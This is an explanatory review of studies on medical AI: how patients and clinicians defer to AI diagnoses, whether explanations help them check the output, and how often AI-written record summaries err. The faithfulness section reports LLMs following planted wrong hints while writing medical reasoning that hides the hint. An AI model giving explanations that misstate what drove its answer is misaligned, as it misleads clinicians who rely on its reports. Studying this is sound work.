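The 153 primary care physicians in the study had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, and they could list up to three possibilities. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

The physicians' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI and about 33% with it. The share of cases with a right answer among their three choices rose from 16% to about 60%, which suggests that they often added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of their first choice changed by at most 2 points. They gained most from the prediction alone (26 points) and least from the LLM explanation (18 points), though this difference could be due to chance.

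Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protects them from the AI's errors. The evidence for this is weak, because wrong advice cannot lower an accuracy of 11.5% by much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another suggested by the AI would score zero both times, so the results cannot show how often this happened.

The physicians would have scored about 79% by copying the AI, so they seem to have relied on it too little. Their caution would have made more sense at the model's actual accuracy, which was only 48% averaged over the four main diseases. The model did better in the experiment because the researchers had selected the photographs.

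The two groups did different tasks, so their results cannot show that physicians are harder to mislead than lay people. The melanoma task had only one wrong answer, so anyone who gave up a right answer because of the AI lost accuracy. To separate expertise from the task, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. After adjustment, the students were about 7 percentage points more likely than the physicians to be what Xu and colleagues call "deferential", meaning that all their right answers were on cases where the AI was right.

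This measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. Each participant saw only two or three cases on which the AI was wrong, and anyone who would have missed those cases without the AI still counts as deferential. Students are more likely to miss them because they know less dermatology. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay participants had been less accurate without the AI (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The definition would produce some of this difference by itself, though the people who most need help may well be the easiest to mislead, as Xu argues in Zewe's article.

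Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with LLM explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08). Lay people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with LLM explanations when the AI was wrong.

The researchers also had some participants answer before seeing the AI's output, while others saw it from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay participants by 8 percentage points on average, which was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who got LLM explanations, it raised the share by 19 points, which Columbia DBMI presents as a weakness in their resistance to deferring. But each combination of order and output had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people.

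### When the patient has to describe the problem

The AI in the melanoma task had the same photograph as the participant, but a chatbot usually receives only what the user types. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 1,298 people in the UK.

Participants read a description of symptoms, written as if the symptoms were their own, and named the conditions that might be responsible. They also chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used one of three LLMs or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

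| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which had no LLM, as among the LLM users. If a third of the LLM users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The LLMs alone chose the right action in 56% of cases on average. Participants did so in about 43%, with no significant difference between those with and without an LLM. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

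The table shows that the exchange broke down at two points. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation, partly because users left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. Sixteen began with incomplete information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Participants also did poorly at choosing among the LLM's suggestions. On average, an LLM mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants named 1.3. Only 34% of the LLM's suggestions were right, compared with 39% of the participants' answers, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The LLMs' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

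Both this result and the melanoma result are what one would expect from people who cannot judge a diagnosis for themselves, although the two groups' behavior looks quite different at first. Such people tend to follow the advice when they are given a single answer, as participants in the melanoma task did too readily when it was wrong. They struggle to pick the right answer when they are given several, as these participants did.

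The three LLMs date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Better medical knowledge alone would not solve the first problem, that users leave out symptoms, because these LLMs already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. A chatbot that asked for missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might solve much of it, but developers would have to test this with real people. When Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

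### Does it help to tell people about a tool's limits?

If lay people cannot judge individual answers, a developer might at least tell them when the tool tends to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 people in the UK in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Participants saw 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heat map. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

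Beforehand, one group got only basic information. Three other groups also saw example predictions: one group saw confident ones, one saw unconfident ones and one saw both. The fifth group saw both kinds and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same.

The people who had learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than those with only basic information (about 73 compared with 67 out of 100). Their trust did not differ significantly from that of the people who had seen both kinds of example, so the warning itself may have had no effect. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Openly describing a tool's weaknesses might raise trust by making its developer seem honest, but the experiment did not test this.

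Participants' ratings did not come closer to the tool's real performance over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never found out which predictions were wrong. They also gave nearly the same ratings for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so they may not have distinguished between the three. Since participants made no diagnoses of their own, the experiment cannot show whether the warning would have changed what they did.

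The warning was also hard to use. People learned from it that the AI could be unstable, but not which of the 15 predictions were affected, and they could not take another photograph to find out.

### What can a lay person check?

Someone with a real mole could take that second photograph. If the answer changes with the lighting or the angle, it is unreliable. A chatbot's user can run a similar check by describing the same symptoms in a new conversation. The person who was told to lie down in a dark room might have got different advice on a second try. Getting the same answer twice proves much less, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

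Lay people can also check the AI's input, such as whether a photograph is sharp and shows the right mole, and whether they have mentioned all their symptoms. They often have relevant information that the AI lacks. For example, a single photograph cannot show change over time, the last item in the ABCDE rule, but the patient may know that the mole has doubled in size since the summer.

Patients find it much harder to judge what the evidence means. A patient can confirm that a mole is asymmetrical but usually does not know how many harmless moles are too. She also cannot tell whether an explanation omits the most important sign, or whether the model's stated confidence of 90% is justified. An explanation that mentions only visible features encourages her to make the only check she can, but confirming those features may be a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right.

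### When is it reasonable to defer?

The participants in the melanoma task scored 75.8% with the AI's help but would have scored 83.3% by copying it every time. On average, they followed the AI too little, even though its errors misled them.

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so whichever is more accurate overall is right in more of the disagreements. This holds even if both tend to fail on the same cases. If the participants' errors without the AI were unrelated to the AI's errors, they would disagree with it on about 37 photographs in 100, and the AI would be right on 25 of those and the person on 12. A person who cannot tell which 12 they got right would do best to follow the AI on all 37.

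The deferential participants began about 7 points behind the others but were about as accurate with the AI's help. In the model by Amin and colleagues, a person who adds little to the AI's information and is bad at combining it with her own does best to leave the decision to the AI. A patient who defers for this reason is not being careless, though she will follow every error the AI makes. She should override it only in the kinds of case where she would be right more than half the time, perhaps because she has information that the AI lacks.

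The argument depends on the tool being more accurate than the patient, which she may be unable to check. Ventura and colleagues cite a review of skin apps that found limited validation and inconsistent information about the evidence behind them. An app that does well on clear, selected photographs may also do worse on a blurred one taken in a bathroom. A chatbot's accuracy helps the patient only if she tells it her symptoms.

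Accuracy in the experiment can also be misleading because half of the photographs showed melanomas. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 of the moles people photograph is a melanoma, and that the tool is right 83% of the time for both melanomas and harmless moles. The chance of melanoma would be about 5% after a "melanoma" result and about 0.2% after a "harmless" result. Someone who called every mole harmless would be right 99% of the time, more often than the tool, but would miss every melanoma.

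In this example, a patient who gets the answer "melanoma" should see a doctor but should not believe that she probably has cancer. If the answer is "harmless", she can usually wait, unless the mole is changing or worries her for another reason. A missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment, so she should require stronger evidence to act on a reassuring answer than on an alarming one.

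A patient has less reason to defer to the AI once she sees a doctor, who can examine her and order a biopsy. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive convinced of a wrong AI diagnosis, and the doctor then has to talk them out of it as well as find the right one. Xu suggests that patients instead bring what they have noticed and what they want to ask. This would also help the doctor avoid counting the same evidence twice, because a chatbot's diagnosis is usually based on the same symptoms the patient will describe.

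## Do explanations help clinicians check the AI?

An explanation can persuade readers that the AI's output is right, or give them something to check against the source data. Persuasion makes people follow more of the AI's advice whether or not it is right, as seemed to happen when lay people judged moles with the LLM explanations. Effective checking leads people to follow more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice.

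Suppose an AI reports a broken rib and explains that "this pattern is highly typical of a fracture." That might convince a doctor, but it gives her nothing specific to check. If the explanation is instead that "the outer edge of the left seventh rib is interrupted," she can look at that spot on the X-ray and see whether there is a break.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. For example, someone told that a maze has a way out must solve it to be sure, but if the AI draws the path, they can check it in seconds. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published comparisons. In 21, people using explained AI advice did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but they also did so without the explanations. In the remaining five, they did so only with the explanations, and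 these were the only comparisons in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. This pattern is not conclusive, because they made those judgements after the results were published. The five comparisons also involved mazes and quiz-like questions rather than patients.

### How software produces an explanation

In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) distinguishes models that people can understand directly from methods that explain a model afterwards. A doctor can understand a score that gives two points for age over 65 and one for a fast pulse, because they can redo the sum. Large image models and LLMs contain far too many numbers for that, so developers use separate methods to explain them, and all the usual methods can misrepresent the model.

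Heat maps often come from a method called LIME. It hides parts of the image, runs the model again on each altered copy and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. The parts that count most in the formula get the strongest colour. As Hildt notes, the formula only approximates the model. She describes a study in which three models sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each model. The models may have used different evidence, or LIME may have misrepresented some of them, and a doctor could not tell which from the coloured scans. Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the output. A bright patch over the lung could mean the model responded to a tumour, an old scar or a tube.

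To find similar cases, the software turns every image into a list of numbers and retrieves the past images whose numbers are closest to the new image's. The doctor can see that the images look alike but not which similarities led the software to match them. Two X-rays might match because both patients have pneumonia, or because the same portable machine took both. The selection can also be one-sided. In the melanoma experiment, people saw only images that shared the AI's diagnosis, so the examples always seemed to support it.

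Feature weights show how much each input raised or lowered a score. The best-known method, SHAP, measures how much the score changes when an input is added, and averages that change over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk of sepsis with no information about the patient, 30% with only the lactate result, 20% with only the heart rate, and 60% with both. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the heart rate, so its weight is 30. The heart rate adds 10 or 30, so its weight is 20. The two weights add up to the full 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

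Such weights describe the model, not the patient's body. A large weight for insulin in the kidney model that Carriero and colleagues simulated would not mean that insulin damages the kidneys. When a model has dozens of inputs, the software also has to estimate the weights from a sample of the possible input combinations, some of which no real patient would have.

### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

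An LLM generates its reasoning as it does any other text, one word or part of a word at a time. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reading an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful, because a model can give correct and complete reasons that had no influence on its answer. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

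*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 exam-style medical questions. Each model had to explain its answer in up to five steps and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weak evidence that the explanations misstated how the models reached their answers, because a case often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who lost one of them would usually give the same answer too.

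Their other test is harder to dismiss. They added a hint to each question, naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Readers would often have seen medical reasons for an answer the model would not have given without the hint.

A referral letter that mentions "probable pneumonia" might influence an LLM in a similar way, though Afolabi and colleagues tested only blunt hints. If it did, the doctor who wrote the letter could count her own suspicion twice, and she would not be able to tell from the explanation.

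Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in questions for 14 mostly small or older models. When they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic" in one question, a small Llama model still reasoned about the acute kind. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 73% of such changes altered neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. It is more worrying that the reasoning so often did not reflect the new detail.

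*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Across ten models and 3,033 answers, better diagnoses came with better written reasoning (a correlation of 0.85), which the paper presents as evidence against superficial pattern-matching. But reasoning had to match an expert panel's closely to score well, so an argument for a wrong diagnosis could hardly have scored well. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones, perhaps because a model can produce a familiar answer without needing the steps.

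Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. A sentence that directs a doctor to a visible break in a rib helps her even if the model detected the fracture in some other way. Faithfulness matters more to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, because a model that relies on marks left by one brand of X-ray machine may fail when the hospital replaces its machines.

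### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the format of an LLM's explanation affects doctors' diagnoses. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

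One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. One saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short comment on each, and the third saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left all of GPT-4's errors in place.

| | Bare answer | List of five | Step by step |
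|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's diagnosis right (first on the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed the LLM when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the LLM when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with sound and faulty explanations separately.

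Only the step-by-step group clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the LLM was right. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the bare answer does not, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Errors in the step-by-step explanation also did not make them less likely to follow a right diagnosis. They followed right diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 91% when it did not.

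The step-by-step format's 7.2-point advantage over the bare answer came from cases where the LLM was right. Part of the advantage arose because the LLM got 16 of the 20 cases right when it had to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it didn't. Radiologists followed more than 90% of correct diagnoses in this format, so the extra case could account for 4 or 5 of the 7 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the LLM's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group's odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the bare-answer group. But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Participants' accuracy on those cases was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with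 the list, 90% with the bare answer and 78% without AI. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases on which the format made the most difference.

The reasoning may therefore have made right answers easier to accept without making wrong ones more convincing. That would be better than the result with the moles, but the step-by-step version was wrong on only four cases, so there is little evidence about wrong answers. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, and the LLM alone outperformed every group.

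The poor result for the list is surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. In one of their cases, a woman had tumours in her liver and spine and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The right diagnosis, melanoma of the eye, was not on the list. The comments on the four lower options mostly gave reasons why they were less likely than the first, which strengthened the case for a wrong answer.

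The step-by-step output for the same woman gave the right diagnosis, and most of its steps cited findings that a reader could check in the description. But one step, headed "Pathological Confirmation", cited only the removal of the eye. Surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, but the description gave no pathology result. A radiologist who compared this step with the description could see that the heading was unsupported.

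### Boxes and similar images

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an earlier experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues on explanations made of images. In it, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays. They looked at each X-ray alone and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was right in three quarters of cases. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area, which the researchers called a local explanation, or similar images from past patients, which they called a global one. (Hildt uses "local" for explanations of one prediction and "global" for explanations of a whole model.)

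| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI was wrong, the difference between the two kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance. Physicians spent less time on the advice when it came with a box, and they accepted it faster even when it was wrong, although the box showed them exactly where to look. The researchers used this speed of agreement to measure "simple trust", which they describe roughly as reliance without verification. RSNA mentions no group that got the advice without an explanation, so the results cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

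*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared radiologists using an AI with and without explanations to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without a lesion) was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the explanations did not help radiologists find more disease. The gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms, which could spare some patients needless scans.

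The broader literature is also mixed. The review by Jackson and colleagues found that whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did. Strong and colleagues mention a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and others in which highly reassuring explanations were associated with over-reliance.

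Explanations can change how much clinicians trust an AI without changing their decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners saw an AI's reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. They trusted the highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. The cases were too easy to test this effect well, since the doctors were right more than 95% of the time.

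The content of an explanation may affect clinicians' trust less than one would hope. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, when clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, their trust in it was only weakly correlated (0.087) with how much the AI's reasons overlapped with their own. Developers can test whether clinicians use explanations by replacing some with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which clinicians unknowingly received scrambled reasons for an insulin dose. If clinicians follow the advice just as often with scrambled reasons, they are not using the reasons to check it.

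### Where do clinicians look?

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of whether someone used an explanation to check the AI, which accuracy alone cannot show. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive-care doctors with eye-tracking glasses and asked them to treat six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. The doctors chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, then saw an AI's recommended doses on a large screen and could change their own. The recommendation was safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

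Four explanations appeared with each recommendation:

- a comparison with other doses
- the predicted effect on the risk of death
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most

The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation got an average of 94 looks when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that the explanations protected doctors from unsafe advice, though they acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to rule out such an effect.

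The experiment's design gave the explanations little chance to help. For any one patient, they were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or not, so they could not help doctors tell which it was. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for many doctors to recognise without an explanation. The experiment gives better evidence about surveys, because the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

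In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) designed an explanation to send people back to the image. Fifty-six medical students, residents and senior physicians each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, and saw AI advice that was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card had no heat map, confidence score or further verdict.

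| When the AI was wrong | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Glances between the AI's advice and the X-ray, per case | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time looking at the X-ray, per case | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card had a smaller effect when the AI was right, so people seem to have looked back most when they had reason to. They took longer over the whole decision but did not spend a larger share of that time on the X-ray. Han and colleagues acknowledge that more glances could also reflect uncertainty, or having more on the screen to deal with.

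The extra looking did not clearly lead to better decisions. The difference in rejected advice was about nine judgements out of 168 in each group, and Han and colleagues do not claim it as an improvement. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would reject half of the wrong advice, and even the participants with the card did little better. Nearly half of the participants were students, who may have looked in the right place without recognising what they saw. Some of the "wrong" advice may have been right, because the correct answers came from labels in a public dataset and not from a fresh expert reading.

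The same six X-rays always came with the wrong advice, so those images may explain some of the difference in results between right and wrong advice. This does not affect the comparison between people with and without the card, who saw the same images. A larger problem is that the researchers wrote both the advice and the cards. A real AI would have to produce the cards, and it could direct people to look in the wrong place.

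### What makes an explanation checkable?

Clinicians can check an explanation if it includes a specific piece of source data and what they should find there. Han's card had both. A box on an X-ray shows where to look but not what to look for, and the phrase "typical features of pneumonia" does neither. An explanation that cites a laboratory value should include the time of the test, so that clinicians can find the result and check for a newer one.

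The finding must also help to distinguish the diagnosis from other possible diagnoses. Suppose that 80% of melanomas are asymmetrical, but so are 60% of the harmless moles that people worry about. Confirming the asymmetry multiplies the odds of melanoma by 80/60, or about 1.3. If 10% of the moles that people worry about are melanomas, the probability rises only from 10% to 13%. A useful explanation would therefore also include how common the finding is without the disease and which findings count against the diagnosis.

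For some conclusions, clinicians need to check both the AI's findings and the rule that leads from them to the answer. An AI that works out how far a cancer has spread, for example, could identify every tumour deposit correctly and still assign the wrong stage. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists reviewed an AI that did this task. One type of explanation let them verify each deposit on the scan but not how the AI had combined the deposits into a stage.

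Feature weights allow a more limited check. Clinicians can use them to spot a wrong input, but not to confirm that a 40% risk of sepsis is correct, because the chart can't show what will happen tomorrow. If the list includes "breathing room air" and the patient is wearing an oxygen mask, the nurse knows that the score is based on a mistake. A complete list of inputs also helps a doctor avoid double counting findings that the score already includes.

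A check must also take less effort than doing the task from scratch, and the clinician must have the skill to do it. The first condition is easier to meet for a mark on a scan than for an LLM's diagnosis. Even if the explanation fails the check, the AI's answer may still be right.

Explanations are least useful when the AI has missed something. If a clinician finds no fracture where the AI reported one, there may still be one elsewhere, and if the AI reports no fracture, there is no single place to check. Links from an AI-written summary to the original notes have the same weakness, because they let a reader verify what the summary says but do not show what it left out.

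## How reliable are AI-written summaries of patient records?

Few clinicians have time to read a long record in full. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) describes three Norwegian patients whose notes filled 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages. A doctor meeting such a patient for the first time will rely on some kind of summary, even if it is only what she picks up by skimming. Developers offer AI-written summaries to replace at least some of this reading, but they do not usually claim that a risk score can do so. No summary can answer every question a later reader might have, so the safety of a summary depends on what kinds of error it contains and whether readers notice them.

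### How a tool turns a record into a summary

Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, used GPT-4o to write "one-liners", the single sentences in which emergency physicians sum up a patient's history and reason for the visit. Their software first retrieved up to seven documents from the patient's last hospital stay, the most recent of each type, such as the discharge summary or an imaging report. GPT-4o then selected the types that seemed relevant to the patient's main complaint, usually three or four, and wrote the one-liner from those documents.

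Errors can enter at every stage. Retrieval can miss the document that matters, and in this design it would miss any note from an earlier hospital stay. The tool that Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) studied in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), including its own output. One physician complained that only two notes fit. Current models can handle far more text, though Kahl and colleagues warn that longer inputs can confuse them.

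A model can fail to select the right document even when it is available. GPT-4o did not select an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for any of the 23 patients with abdominal pain. Heart attacks sometimes cause pain in the upper abdomen, and an old ECG would then help doctors interpret the new one. Golchini and colleagues consider GPT-4o's choices clinically appropriate, and they probably were for most of these patients.

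Dating errors arise because a record covers many points in time, and a fact can lose its date when the model takes it out of its note. Wording errors arise when the model condenses or connects facts. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tried to limit both kinds of error in summaries for patients with heart failure. GPT-4o first searched each note for a fixed list of items, such as past heart procedures and current medicines, and the software stored each finding with the note's type and date. GPT-4o was then instructed to write the summary from these findings and point out any conflicts between notes.

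### Four kinds of error

Researchers use different names for the errors in summaries, but most fit into four groups:

- An omission is a relevant fact that is in the record but not in the summary. In the evaluation by Kahl and colleagues, one summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered mentioned this.
- An unsupported statement has no basis in the record. In Williams, Bains and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), GPT-4 listed follow-up appointments in rheumatology and neurology that the original note did not mention.
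- A contradiction conflicts with the record. Another summary in that study gave a positive result for HINTS, a bedside test of eye movements that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. The result was negative.
- A misdated fact is true of a different time. One summary gave the final plan as waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice. That had been the plan at a change of shift, and doctors later decided that the patient could safely go home.

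"Hallucination" usually means an unsupported statement, but some researchers also use it for contradictions, which makes counts from different studies hard to compare. Some errors fit both descriptions. In Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues' *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), GPT-4 correctly reported that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine, but wrongly attributed the increase to worsening diabetes. The doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse had not yet been done.

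### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions in a summary are harder to notice than odd statements. If a summary lists a hysterectomy for a male patient, a doctor will probably check the record. But a summary that leaves out a kidney transplant assessment looks just like the summary of a patient who isn't having one, so the doctor can only discover the omission by checking the record.

A doctor who knows the patient may remember a fact that the summary left out, and a fixed list of headings can make some omissions visible, because a reader who sees an empty line under "allergies" may ask about it. Neither helps when the missing fact is unexpected and the doctor doesn't know the patient. Some false statements are also hard to spot, since a wrong dose or date can look ordinary.

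The physicians who tested the heart-failure summaries seemed to understand that a summary can leave things out. Verma and colleagues asked them factual questions about each patient and recorded whether they used the summary alone or also opened the record. The physicians relied on the summary alone for 83% of answers about past heart procedures, but for only 28% of answers about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart medicine. If a summary mentions no such reason, there may be none, or the model may have omitted it.

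Readers may not catch visible errors much more often than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. Messages are much shorter than records, so the result may not carry over to summaries, but it suggests that readers miss many errors they could in principle see.

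### How often do summaries go wrong?

In 2024, Kahl and colleagues asked ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, to test a summary tool that Epic had built into its record system. The hospital had not yet put the tool into use. The physicians tried it on recent patients' records and wrote comments on 147 summaries. They made 71 positive remarks. They mentioned missing information 46 times, technical limits (such as the cap on length) 27 times and confusing information 20 times. Only five comments concerned invented or wrong information.

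One of those five was about aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Kahl and colleagues write that the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but the physician's comment they quote describes the opposite change. Either change could affect treatment, because severe stenosis may require a new valve, while doctors often only monitor moderate stenosis. Either word would seem plausible to someone who had not read the cardiologist's note.

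These numbers are counts of comments, not error rates, because nobody systematically checked each summary against the record. If physicians overlook omissions more easily than inventions, the true imbalance could be larger than 46 to 5. But some of the 46 may reflect what a particular specialist wanted to read, because the tool gave emergency physicians and family doctors the same kind of summary although they look for different things. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, so newer versions may omit less.

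Williams and colleagues systematically checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits for errors. They gave GPT-4 one emergency physician's note per visit, typically about 800 words long, and had two trainee emergency physicians compare each summary with the note. They found that 47% of the summaries omitted something relevant, 42% contained an unsupported statement and 10% contained a contradiction, while a third had no errors. Because GPT-4 had the whole note, failed retrieval could not have caused these errors.

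The 42% figure would probably be lower in real use. The researchers used notes with identifying details removed, and GPT-4 sometimes filled in the blanks, which accounts for 15 of the 48 unsupported statements they list. Most errors were also minor, and the average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Only three errors scored 4 or more. In one, GPT-4 filled a blank by writing that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke emergency procedure, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

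More recent data come from ChatEHR, which lets Stanford clinicians ask an LLM about a patient's whole record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) analysed 719 summaries from the tool's first three months of general use in late 2025. They split each summary into single claims and checked these against the record. The average summary contained 1.60 claims that contradicted the record and 0.73 that the record did not support, though half the summaries had at most one such claim. In an earlier sample, the errors mostly involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the purpose of a patient's care.

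Contradictions were more common than inventions in the Stanford study, while Williams and colleagues found the reverse. This may be because a record that spans years contains many similar dates and values to mix up, but the two teams also used different models and methods. The Stanford figures don't cover omissions, because the analysis started from the claims in each summary and so couldn't find facts the summary had left out.

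ChatEHR has also found information that people missed. One user described a lymph node biopsy that doctors could not diagnose after almost 70 laboratory stains. The tool found a diagnosis made elsewhere, which led them to a definite answer. A fair account of reliability has to include what a busy doctor would have overlooked without the summary.

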